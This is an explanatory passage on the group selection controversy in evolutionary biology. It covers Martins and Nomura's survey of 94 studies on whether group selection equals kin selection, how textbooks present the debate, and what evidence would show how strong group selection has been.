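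Some theorists question whether group selection is a separate process from individual selection. Groups in Traulsen and Nowak's model split only because their members multiply, so the same births increase the numbers of both individuals and groups. The distinction is clearer when a whole group is destroyed at once, for instance in a war, because its destruction need not result from differences in how fast individuals reproduce.

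Textbooks add to the confusion. Greene and colleagues examined nine that are widely used in courses on evolution and animal behaviour. Seven defined group selection as differences in survival between groups, and only three described selection acting on individuals and groups at once. A student who learns only the first definition could reasonably think that group selection requires groups to die.

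### What 94 studies disagreed about

Martins and Nomura searched for studies of group selection models and coded the 94 that fitted their criteria. Of these, 68 discussed whether group selection is equivalent to kin selection or inclusive fitness:

| Position | Studies |
|---|---|
| It depends on the case, or the position is mixed | 39 |
| Equivalent in form, but different as explanations | 14 |
| Equivalent, without qualification | 12 |
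| Not equivalent | 3 |

Few theorists hold either extreme view. Martins and Nomura argue that the dispute persists partly because people are asking different questions. One can ask which entities succeed or fail because of their traits, which pass those traits on, which have adaptations of their own, or which benefit in the end. In Williams's example, two biologists could agree that fast herds outlast slow ones and still disagree about whether a herd has adaptations.

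Their counts only partly support this argument, because the literature does not divide neatly into two schools. Of the 81 studies they could compare, 56 were mainly about which entities succeed or fail and 21 were mainly about adaptation, but studies of both kinds were equally likely to count individuals or groups. Researchers who wanted to explain adaptations also did not use clearly different methods from those who wanted to explain changes in a population.

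One author did all the coding, and nobody checked whether a second reader would have made the same judgements. The search also left out books, including Sober and Wilson's *Unto Others* (1998). It selected papers about models of group selection, so biologists who study kin selection without mentioning groups hardly appear in it.

### Whether group selection was strong

Evidence could settle only the original dispute, which was about how strong group selection has been in nature. The equivalence of kin selection and group selection does not settle it, because the tiny genetic F between neighbouring peoples in Kasai is an equally serious obstacle to cooperation whether one calls it relatedness or a difference between groups.

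The equivalence of kin and group selection rules out the common argument that group selection must be weak because kin selection explains cooperation so well. If the two are the same process, an ant colony of close relatives is an example of both strong kin selection and strong group selection. The sceptics of the 1960s had a stronger case about groups whose members are not closely related, and the remaining dispute is about those groups.

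To settle the dispute for a given species, researchers would need F for cooperation itself, its benefit and loss to fitness, and records of which groups died and who replaced them. They would also need to know whether groups compete mainly with their neighbours, because of the cancellation effect that Akdeniz and van Veelen describe. Hardly any study has measured all of these.

Textbooks often treat the matter as closed. Greene and colleagues, who study multilevel selection and want it taught more widely, found 33 passages about the controversy in the nine textbooks they examined. Two thirds did not support multilevel selection, and 9% supported it fully. Among the passages that presented individual selection as the better explanation, 62% gave no reason, and 31% stated that individual selection is always the stronger force. The contextual analyses from the field contradict that last claim,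 but few of them measured cooperation, so they do not show how often selection between groups has been strong enough to spread it.
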